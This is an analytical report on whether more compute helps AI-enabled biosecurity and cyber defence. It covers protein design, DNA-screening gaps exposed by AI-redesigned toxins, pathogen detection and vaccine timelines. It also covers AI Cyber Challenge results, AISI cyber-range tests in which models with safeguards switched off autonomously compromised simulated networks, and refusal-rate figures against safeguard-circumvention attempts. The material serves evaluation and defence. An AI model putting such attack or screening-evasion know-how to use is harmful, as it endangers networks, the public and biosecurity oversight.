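Zhu and colleagues began with an antibody that had once worked. Designing a protein from scratch is harder, but Kaelber estimates that the share of designs that attached to their target rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half by 2025. At that rate, a laboratory needs to test about two designs to find one that attaches, instead of about a thousand.

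In November 2026 OpenAI showed that general-purpose models can do some of this work. Its paper *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding to all five targets in one experiment. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the detailed counts.

| Task | Designs tested | Attached to target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
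| Redesigned parts of six nanobodies (very small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The second and third tasks were easier because the original proteins already attached to their targets. In the first task, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Its success rate was below the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, although the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. The new finding is that a general-purpose model can design the shape of a working protein using only reasoning and ordinary programming tools. Defenders with access to such a model may not need to train their own.

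Further improvements in the success rate would save far fewer tests than earlier ones did. Raising the rate from one in a thousand to 10.9 percent saves about 990 tests per success, while raising it from 10.9 to 50 percent saves about seven. More compute might be more useful for improving other properties, such as potency or heat tolerance, since a protein that attaches to a virus may still be a poor drug.

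Companies are working on those properties. The Latent Labs Team (2025), in *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2*, found that antibodies it had designed from scratch provoked little immune reaction in tests on samples from human donors. Generate Biomedicines' *First-in-Human Results for GB-0669* describes a randomised trial of a COVID-19 antibody that the company had improved with AI. The trial measured safety and how long the drug lasted in the body in healthy volunteers, so it could not show whether the antibody prevents or treats disease. Another company's re-engineered antibody, VYD222, has reached patients. Yuan, West and colleagues (2025), in *Structural and functional analysis of VYD222*, note that it received emergency authorisation in the United States for some people with weak immune systems. Private firms can clearly do this work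 when the drug has a market, but their COVID-19 products are weaker evidence that they would do it for a disease that may never appear.

### Screening DNA orders

The same design tools can undermine synthesis screening. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DNA companies' screening software would recognise AI-redesigned versions of known harmful proteins. The researchers worked only on computers and did not make the proteins.

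Jacob Beal, a co-author whose team makes one of the screening tools, entered 10,000 redesigned versions of one toxin, and The Tech (2025) reports that the tool caught almost none of them. The researchers worked with the software makers to fix the problem before publishing the study. In a second test, the updated tools caught 97 percent of the sequences that seemed most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec.

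The remaining 3 percent may not be a practical danger, because many redesigned proteins probably would not work. But the researchers could not confirm that without making the proteins. More broadly, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that screening software looks for known threats and cannot yet predict harmful proteins that nobody has designed before.

The researchers kept the most sensitive data and code out of the published paper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, holds them and vets people who ask for access. Others can therefore check and extend the work without the gaps being revealed to everyone. Defensive research can limit its own contribution to proliferation in this way, although the arrangement depends on good vetting and secure storage.

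This study strongly supports the premise that AI can help defence, since AI exposed a serious weakness and the makers repaired it. It gives weaker support for buying more compute, because the repair consisted of updating databases and adjusting software, and the hard part was getting competing companies to cooperate confidentially. Some gaps also have nothing to do with software. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) quotes James Diggans, another co-author, on the need for several layers of control. One is for companies that sell DNA-making equipment to screen their customers, because someone who owns a machine can make DNA without ordering it.

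### Detecting a new pathogen

A laboratory can search for a new pathogen by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, without choosing a target in advance. Most of the material will come from bacteria and other harmless sources. Software compares the sequenced fragments with known sequences, and an AI model may flag a suspicious fragment that has no close match.

Training such models creates the clearest demand for compute. In 2025 a group of American researchers released METAGENE-1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more than 1.5 trillion letters of genetic code from wastewater. In its developers' tests, it recognised sequences from human pathogens better than earlier models did. The result is promising, but the tests used prepared data and do not show that the model would have detected a real outbreak sooner.

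Better software could detect a new virus earlier. Suppose the virus accounts for one in every 100 million fragments in a city's wastewater. A laboratory that sequences a billion fragments will find about ten from the virus. If older software needs ten fragments to raise a reliable alarm and an AI model needs only two, the AI model can raise it when the virus is one-fifth as common. With infections doubling every week, that would be about 2.3 weeks earlier.

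The same laboratory could gain those 2.3 weeks by sequencing five times as much material. If its samples spend two weeks in transit and in a queue, faster handling would save nearly as much time. An AI that is too sensitive might also raise so many false alarms that officials start to ignore them. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, a network of 1,000 sites that each test daily would produce an average of one false alarm a day.

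Compute is only one part of detection, because a government has to collect samples before it can analyse them. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), uses COVID-19 as a stress test of existing monitoring and then discusses infrastructure, finance and governance at length. Google DeepMind (2026) also includes detection in its plans for using AI against biological threats, but these plans don't show how well AI would detect them. Earlier detection has a stronger theoretical case than faster vaccine design, but much less laboratory evidence.

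### Do biologists lack compute or data?

Livermore's own researchers see data as a major limit. In *Machine Learning Models Assisting the Development of Antibody Therapeutics and Vaccines*, Leno da Silva, Landajuela and colleagues explain that the high cost of laboratory measurements severely limits the training data. The public data are also uneven, with far more on COVID-19 than on most diseases. The researchers know of no model that people can fully trust to predict whether an arbitrary antibody will attach to its target. A model may score well in its developers' tests and then fail in another laboratory.

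Some useful tools need hardly any compute. Leno da Silva and colleagues note that ProteinMPNN, which proposes amino acid sequences for a given protein shape, runs in a few seconds on a laptop. Others, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts a protein's shape, need much more. A laboratory that only wants to use existing tools may therefore be short of data and staff, while one that develops new tools may also be short of compute.

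David Baker's Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington is an example of the second kind. UW Medicine's *Institute for Protein Design receives AI computing power* describes a donation of nearly 7 million hours of GPU time from the foundation of Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. The institute expects it to cut the time to train and evaluate models from months to days. If a lack of compute held back a Nobel laureate's laboratory, it probably holds back less famous ones too. But a private foundation filled the gap, donating about seven times as much compute as GUIDE used in simulations for its first antibody.

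Compute can also make up for some of the missing data. Developers have trained protein models partly on shapes predicted by other models, which takes computing power but no laboratory work. But the predictions contain errors, which a new model may learn. A robotic laboratory that produces thousands of reliable measurements would be a better source, and other researchers could use its data for years, except for any that governments restrict. Shankar Sundaram, one of the scientists behind GUIDE, contributed a proposal for a national "data foundry" to the Harvard report. He already has access to some of the world's largest supercomputers, which suggests that computing power does not remove the need for more laboratory data.

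### Where the time went in 2020

The fastest vaccine development in history is a useful test of how much time better design could save. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, by Beijing time. Moderna's vaccine then went through these stages:

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design of the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| First batch and preparation for human trials | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
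| Early human trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial and US emergency authorisation | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |

Design took 2 of the 342 days. If a computer had finished it instantly, the vaccine would have arrived on 16 December instead of 18 December.

Manufacturing does not have its own row because companies expanded their factories and made doses during the trials, while governments took on much of the financial risk. After authorisation, manufacturing seriously limited supply, and a year later fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine. Unequal purchasing and weak health systems, which better vaccine design would not have fixed, were part of the reason.

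The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccines, aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat, a goal it calls the 100 Days Mission. Meeting it would require cutting 242 days from Moderna's timetable, and faster design could save at most two of them.

AI could shorten some of the other stages. It might identify a vaccine that is easier to make, find problems in a production line or help to write the documents that regulators require. On the generous assumption that it halved the 63 days of preparation and cut the early trials by a quarter, the total would fall from 342 days to about 277. That saving would be useful in a pandemic, but the total would still be nearly three times CEPI's target.

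The large trial is the hardest to speed up. Its organisers have to wait until enough unvaccinated participants catch the disease to show that the vaccine makes a difference. With 15,000 people in the placebo group and 0.5 percent of them infected each month, 150 infections would take two months. At 0.1 percent a month, they would take ten months. AI forecasts could help organisers place the trial where infections are about to rise, but they can't remove the wait. American regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the final dose.

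CEPI's target therefore depends on changing the evidence regulators require. They already accept updated flu vaccines based on people's immune responses, without a new trial that counts infections. Zhu and colleagues suggest a similar route for antibodies that differ from an approved one by only a few amino acids. This could save far more time than a new supercomputer, but regulators would need good evidence that the immune response predicts protection, which they may not have for an unfamiliar virus.

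GUIDE also has a 100-day target, but it covers only the work up to the first human trial. Moderna reached that point with its mRNA vaccine in 65 days in 2020. Antibodies usually take longer to manufacture, so GUIDE's goal is still ambitious, but most of the testing would come after it was met.

### What compute can do before an outbreak

Moderna could design its vaccine in two days only because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew which viral protein to use and how to hold it in the right shape. Supporters of public compute can fairly reply that the two-day figure leaves out this earlier research, and that AI could do such research for less-studied viruses.

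R&D World reports that CEPI is applying GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's biology model, to the 100 Days Mission. One target is the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, which caused an outbreak in central Africa in 2026 and had no licensed vaccine. The disease was not new, so vaccine developers had had time to prepare. Their main obstacle was the lack of a profitable market, which public money can correct whether it pays for compute or for trials.

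Some investors are funding preparation for outbreaks. *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a company that has raised $36 million and is designing antibodies against bird flu and viruses that have yet to emerge. That is enough money to design many antibodies, but a small fraction of the usual cost of bringing one to market.

A government could afford the computing for a much larger programme. Preparing an antibody against one virus from each of 25 viral families would take 25 million GPU-hours of simulation, if each antibody needed as much work as GUIDE's first. That is about six months of Isambard-AI's full capacity, and would cost $62.5 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Laboratories would also have to test about 9,400 antibodies, which is feasible with robots that handle hundreds at a time. The programme would probably take more work than this,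 because many viruses have no existing antibody to start from.

The programme would then need 25 first human trials, a way to manufacture each antibody and somebody to keep updating the designs. In the laboratory, the virus could easily escape one of the three antibodies that stopped all 36 COVID-19 variants, although the changes made the virus less fit. A stockpile could therefore be out of date when it was needed. A design that had already passed a safety trial would still be a better starting point than no design at all, but the government would have one only if it paid for the trials as well as the computing.

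## Competitions and simulated networks: AI in cyber attack and defence

Cyberattacks are easier to test than biological ones because researchers can attack a simulated network without endangering anyone. The results are also more striking. By August 2025, AI systems could find and repair software flaws cheaply, and by late 2026 the strongest models could take over a well-secured test network without human help. But most of these tests have no active defender, and AI attackers do much worse in the few that do.

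### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best-known test of AI in cyber defence is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the contest, describes it as the largest competition yet for building fully autonomous systems that find and repair flaws in real open-source software.

The organisers planted flaws in real programs and gave the code to the teams' systems. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, explains that teams scored points for finding a flaw, proving that it existed and repairing it correctly, with rewards for speed and accuracy. The rules banned human help. Requiring proof matters because a tool that reports thousands of flaws that don't exist wastes the time of the people who check them.

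DARPA (2024) published the semifinal results, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives those of the final.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

These totals combine all the teams' work, so a single system may have done much worse. In the final, the systems searched 54 million lines of code and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

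The 18 real flaws are in some ways better evidence than the planted ones, because the organisers could not have made them artificially easy to find. Twelve were in programs written in Java and six in programs written in C, a language common in operating systems and other basic software. The teams supplied 11 repairs, all for Java, so the contest produced no example of an AI system repairing a real flaw in C. However, the numbers are small, and the teams did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws.

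The finalists together repaired 80 percent of the planted flaws they found. In the simple model of finding and repairing flaws, this puts them past the turning point after which more compute on both sides helps defenders. The semifinalists were well short of their own turning point. However, the contest counted a flaw as repaired once a system had written a working patch, while the model counts it only once users have also installed the patch, which can take far longer in deployed software.

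DARPA required teams to release their systems before they could collect their prizes. Four of the seven finalists' systems became open source on the day of the results, and the others were to follow within weeks. Attackers can therefore use them to find flaws, without needing the part that writes repairs. DARPA's reason for the release was that the usual methods of finding and patching flaws are slow, expensive and dependent on a limited workforce. The risk is reasonable for tools that find flaws in public code, since a capable attacker could already search the same code, but DARPA did not publish an estimate of how much the release would help attackers and defenders.

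The scores reflect what AI could do in mid-2025, and general-purpose models have since gone well beyond that in finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the OpenAI model, reports an average success rate of 100 percent on individual tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), notes that models often solve more than 80 percent of problems on the leading cyber benchmarks. None of these figures measures repair, so they don't show how much the contest's 68 percent would rise today.

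*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that AI-assisted teams were faster in contests on the training platform Hack The Box, but that the top human team solved more of the challenges.

### What the contest cost

DARPA's most quoted figure is an average cost of $152 per task, which it compared with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders who report a flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a successful task as a proof of a flaw, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these. Several teams could also succeed at the same task, so the figure is not the cost of a repair.

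The slides put the total spending on computing and language models at $359,000. The teams repaired 54 different flaws, 43 planted and 11 real:

$359,000 ÷ 54 repairs ≈ $6,650 per repair

That figure is high for a single system, because seven teams were paying to look for the same flaws. The average team spent about $51,000, which would have been about $950 per repair if it had made all 54 alone. The cost for one team working alone is probably between these two figures, which is still cheap for repairing an important flaw.

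Language models accounted for $82,000 of the spending, or 23 percent. The rest went on ordinary computing, which these systems need to run and test programs. A government that arranges model access for its cyber defenders should therefore check that they can also afford the computing needed to test the models' output.

DARPA planned to award $29.5 million in prizes over the whole competition, about 82 times what the finalists' systems spent on computing in the scored round. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also gave the finalists a combined $1.05 million in model credits, some of which the teams needed for development. Public money mostly paid for incentives and organisation, while companies donated much of the AI. This suggests that private firms will supply compute for defence if someone else organises the work, and that a state can get good results without owning the chips.

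Getting the tools used on real software cost more per flaw. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA offered a further $1.4 million in prizes to finalists who found and fixed flaws in important software, and that the finalists had found 83 flaws by March 2026. That is about $17,000 per flaw if DARPA paid the full amount. The teams also had to work with the software's maintainers, which the contest had not required.

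### From puzzles to whole networks

Most early tests of AI in cyber attack were "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) moved on to simulated networks, called cyber ranges. The puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that a real attacker has to avoid. They also tested one skill at a time, while a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines.

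AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a small, weakly defended company network. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model became the first to complete the attack, in April 2026. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

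A month later, a newer version of the same model completed both, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. AISI had meanwhile begun building harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built it without deliberately leaving a way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

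| Range | Model | Results published in 2026 | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
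| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models received only an objective and did original security research to achieve it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

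Twelve successes in 12 runs could overstate the model's reliability, but not by much. If its true success rate were below 78 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding every time.

These results are more direct evidence of uplift than a biology test's, because the Astra models carried out the whole cyberattack themselves, while a novice who asks a model for help with a virus still has to do the laboratory work. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But an unskilled person with an unrestricted version and a way to reach a similar network would need to do little more than state the goal.

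### What the test conditions change

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Members of the public, who use the models with safeguards on, would find it harder to get such results. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent.

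A refusal rate of 91.5 percent gives less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. But a long attack may require the model to agree many times, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. Safeguards should stop many casual attackers, but they offer no protection if somebody steals the model or an open-weight model becomes equally capable.

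The models also had a better starting position than AISI intended, because a configuration mistake let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is therefore weak evidence that they could break into such a company from outside. It better represents an attacker who is already inside the network, perhaps because an employee fell for a fraudulent email. This situation is common enough that the result is still worrying.

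The missing defenders may make the largest difference. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody, human or AI, was watching for intruders or responding to alerts. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and each step has the same chance of alerting a defender who then stops the attack:

chance of success = (1 − chance of being stopped at each step)^32

If defenders have a 1 percent chance of stopping the attack at each step, a model that would otherwise always succeed still does so 72 percent of the time. At 5 percent its success rate falls to 19 percent, and at 10 percent to 3 percent. Even moderately alert defenders could therefore make such a model fail most of the time. But an attacker can try many networks. At a 19 percent success rate, someone who spent $168 on each of 100 similar networks would break into about 19 of them for $16,800.

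Some other differences from real networks also made the range easier to attack. AISI had switched off one Windows protection because it did not work well with the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. But the network was small and tidy, with no real users to deceive and no forgotten old equipment, so a real company could be easier to attack in those respects. Zorz adds that AISI thought a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

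The evaluators also appear to disagree about well-protected targets. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI thinks its own results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that threshold by producing working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is a single simulated network, so it cannot establish the first. It is good evidence for the second if a network with a configuration mistake and no human defenders counts as hardened.

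Sceptics also argue, according to Epoch AI, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not cause a catastrophe. This is a fair reason to doubt that benchmark scores translate directly into damage. It is weaker evidence of what would happen without safeguards, and GPT-5.5 is older than either Astra model.

### AI defenders against AI attackers

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) compared how often AI attackers succeeded against networks with and without AI defenders. The tests used training networks from Hack The Box, eight smaller scenarios with 2 to 30 machines, and two military-grade simulations with about 15 and 20 machines. Depending on the test, attackers succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time without defenders and 0 to 55 percent of the time with them.

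The best defender, Claude Opus 4.6, kept the attacker out of all 15 machines in a military intelligence scenario. It did less well in a company scenario, but the attacker still took three times as long to break in and compromised 45 percent fewer machines. The researchers gave the defenders the same general instructions in every scenario, and think instructions suited to the company would have closed much of the gap.

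These contests are the best direct evidence here that AI can strengthen the defence of a live network. Their main weakness is their age. Opus 4.6 completed only half the steps in The Last Ones on average, so the contests cannot show whether an AI defender would stop GPT-6.2 Astra. A defender running on Astra might stop it, but neither AISI's results nor Irregular's include a test of this.

Irregular did test one relevant skill, evasion, and found almost no progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent, even though Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. If that score reflects how well a model avoids detection on a real network, active defenders may do better against the new models than Zero Energy suggests.

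Ordinary security settings can also make AI attacks much less successful. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents could keep their access to a system after breaking in. It gave them three tries at each of 128 tasks, with the system's built-in defences off and then on. Turning the defences on cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 40.6 to 13.3 percent. The agents often mistook a security block for an ordinary error, a weakness that better models may overcome. For now, an organisation could prevent about two-thirds of that model's successes by turning on protections it already has, which takes staff time but hardly any compute.

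AI defenders also depend on basic security work such as monitoring. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* found that monitoring was the critical variable in the contests and that the AI defenders made some of the same security mistakes as human teams. A hospital that does not record activity on its network would get little from an AI defender, however much compute the government provided.

### How much compute defenders need

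The median attack on Zero Energy cost $168, about the same as a successful task in DARPA's contest, which cost $152. But a repair to a widely used program can protect everyone who installs it, while an attack gives the attacker only one network. Even at $6,650, a repair costs no more than 40 such attacks. Publicly funded compute therefore protects the most organisations when it is used to repair software that many of them share.

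A shared patch cannot correct mistakes in how each organisation has set up its own network. AISI's configuration mistake, for example, survived in a network that experts had spent months securing. Organisations have to look for such mistakes themselves, and the models that attacked Zero Energy could help.

If 10,000 British hospitals, councils, utilities and companies each ran one such test a month at $168, the total would be about $20 million (£15 million) a year, roughly a fifth of the £70 million the government has promised its new vulnerability centre. If each test created a day's work for an engineer at £400, the labour would cost £48 million a year, more than three times as much as the AI. A shortage of compute is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to this kind of defence.

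Continuous defence is much more expensive, because the attacker chooses when to attack and the defender has to be ready all year. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack cost about $11 an hour. Running an AI defender at that rate around the clock would cost about $96,000 a year, and 10,000 of them would cost about £710 million, well above the £479 million in Britain's whole AI security package. If each defender ran only when something looked suspicious, say 5 percent of the time, the total would fall to about £36 million. A bank might pay for constant protection itself, but many hospitals could not, so this is where a subsidy for inference would be most useful. The size of the subsidy would depend heavily on how well cheaper software can detect when the expensive model is needed.

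More compute improves a given model's results. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept getting further through The Last Ones as it used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million per attempt. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* found that an attacker's success depended most on the choice of model. The Decoder reports that Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, while the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only reached about the level of Claude Opus 4.5, some seven months behind the leaders. A government with thousands of chips but only open-weight models would therefore probably have missed the route that GPT-6.2 Astra found for $168.

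## Field records: finding and repairing flaws in real software

AI now finds flaws in real software much faster than people repair them, at least where volunteers maintain the code. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Companies that search and repair their own code have done far better, sometimes with weaker models. The field records support the premise that AI can help cyber defence, but suggest that many defenders are shorter of people than of compute.

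### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. It first gave access to about 50 organisations, chosen because many others depend on their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says these partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare.

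Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, because companies often repair their own software without announcing it. The record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) has since published those for November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
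| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6% of those reported) | 629 (12%) |

Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and confirmed that 94 percent were real. This rate overstates how useful the findings are, because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. It also excludes the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

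VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the most detailed criticism of the project. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 fixes, but the figure of 629 is the better count of released patches. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) traced the discrepancy to VulnCheck's use of a narrower category in Anthropic's records. VulnCheck also treated a jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself had listed twice, so these duplicates waste reviewers' time but aren't evidence that anyone else had found the flaws.

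VulnCheck's evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is harder to dismiss. Curl's maintainers had ruled on 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, and the other six were of low severity. Curl is only one project, but the contrast with the 94 percent rate suggests that outside checking makes AI reports much more useful. In a much smaller search, Cornelißen checks every flaw and sends the maintainers a reproducible proof. Maintainers have repaired the flaws in 80 percent of its 120 reports, though this figure is also self-reported and covers only 15 projects.

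The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic has partly answered this by publishing a digital fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. When it releases the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint. A match can show that Anthropic didn't invent the flaw afterwards, but not that the flaw mattered.

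### One flaw from discovery to installation

Mythos Preview found a critical flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The model also wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so a fake bank site could have looked genuine.

Before Anthropic reports a flaw like this, its staff or an outside firm normally reproduce it, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainers then have to understand the problem and write a patch that doesn't break anything else. By convention, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. WolfSSL's maintainers had released their patch by 22 May, and Anthropic held back its technical analysis for some weeks after that.

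A patch protects a device only once it is installed there. The manufacturer of a camera or a router, for example, has to add the new version of wolfSSL to its own software and get customers to install the update. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and warns that this doesn't guarantee wide installation. The 629 patches therefore mean that at most 629 of the known flaws have been fixed everywhere the software is used.

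Most flaws don't get as far as the one in wolfSSL. In November, more than 25,000 possible flaws had not yet been reviewed by anyone outside Anthropic. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed many flaws it lacks the capacity to report. Reported flaws also wait to be fixed. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, so most of them knew about the flaws, but far fewer had released a fix.

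Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports still without a known patch, even if no more arrived. The actual time should be shorter, because some reports are wrong, Anthropic misses some patches, and many reports were only weeks old. But the backlog was clearly growing, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

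Anthropic's progress report also gives two weeks as the average time to patch a serious flaw. That average can include only flaws that maintainers had already patched, and the project was less than seven weeks old, so it leaves out any flaw that takes seven weeks or more to patch.

In the simple model of finding and repairing flaws, more compute for both sides always helps attackers if defenders repair half or less of what they find. The open-source repair rate, 12 percent, is well below that, though it may rise as maintainers work through the reports. Attackers don't know about most of the unrepaired flaws, but anyone with a similar AI model could find them.

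### Companies that repair their own code

Google can manage nearly every stage of finding and repairing flaws in its Chrome browser. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports 1,072 security fixes in two successive versions, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. AI models write several possible fixes for most flaws, a second AI agent criticises them, and others write tests. Google's developers then review the result. Checking and fixing an urgent flaw, then testing and releasing the patch, takes one or two days. After that, the main delay is often waiting for users to restart the browser.

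That delay is dangerous because Chrome's code is public, so attackers can learn about a flaw from the fix. Google is testing two security releases a week and developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs. Few other software makers can update their users' machines like this.

Google also uses AI to keep new flaws out of its code. Big Sleep, which finds flaws, and CodeMender, which repairs them, check changes to Chrome every day. In May 2026 Google's automated checks blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities before release. Nobody has to disclose a flaw caught at this stage or install a patch for it, so checking code before release is probably the best use of compute in the whole process.

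CodeMender had a slower start outside Google. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Using advanced AI to fix critical software vulnerabilities*, reported that it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, or about three a week. The difference from Chrome partly reflects how much AI has improved since, but these fixes also have to satisfy maintainers who don't work for Google.

Anthropic's own figures show the same divide. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model that is worse at finding flaws, patched more than 2,100 in three weeks, mostly in code they owned. By then, volunteers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. These groups faced different flaws and counted them differently, but a better model didn't make up for a shortage of people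 with the time and authority to change the code.

### Compute or maintainers?

Anthropic has given defenders far more in model credits than in cash. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund of model credits for open-source security. The company had donated $4 million to open-source security organisations through Glasswing. Google and other donors have given $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers handle vulnerability reports.

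Suppose an engineer takes three working days to check a flaw, fix it and release the patch, works 220 days a year and costs $150,000 a year. Patching the 4,458 flaws without a known patch would then take about 61 engineer-years and cost $9 million, roughly a quarter of the face value of Anthropic's credits. At ten days per flaw, the cost would be about $30 million, which is still small for a government.

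Money doesn't lead to repairs immediately, though, because a new engineer has to learn the code, and a volunteer who has run a project for 20 years may not want to hand it over. Credits can help if maintainers use them to test patches or weed out bad reports, and Anthropic's fund is partly for automating such work, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept each patch.

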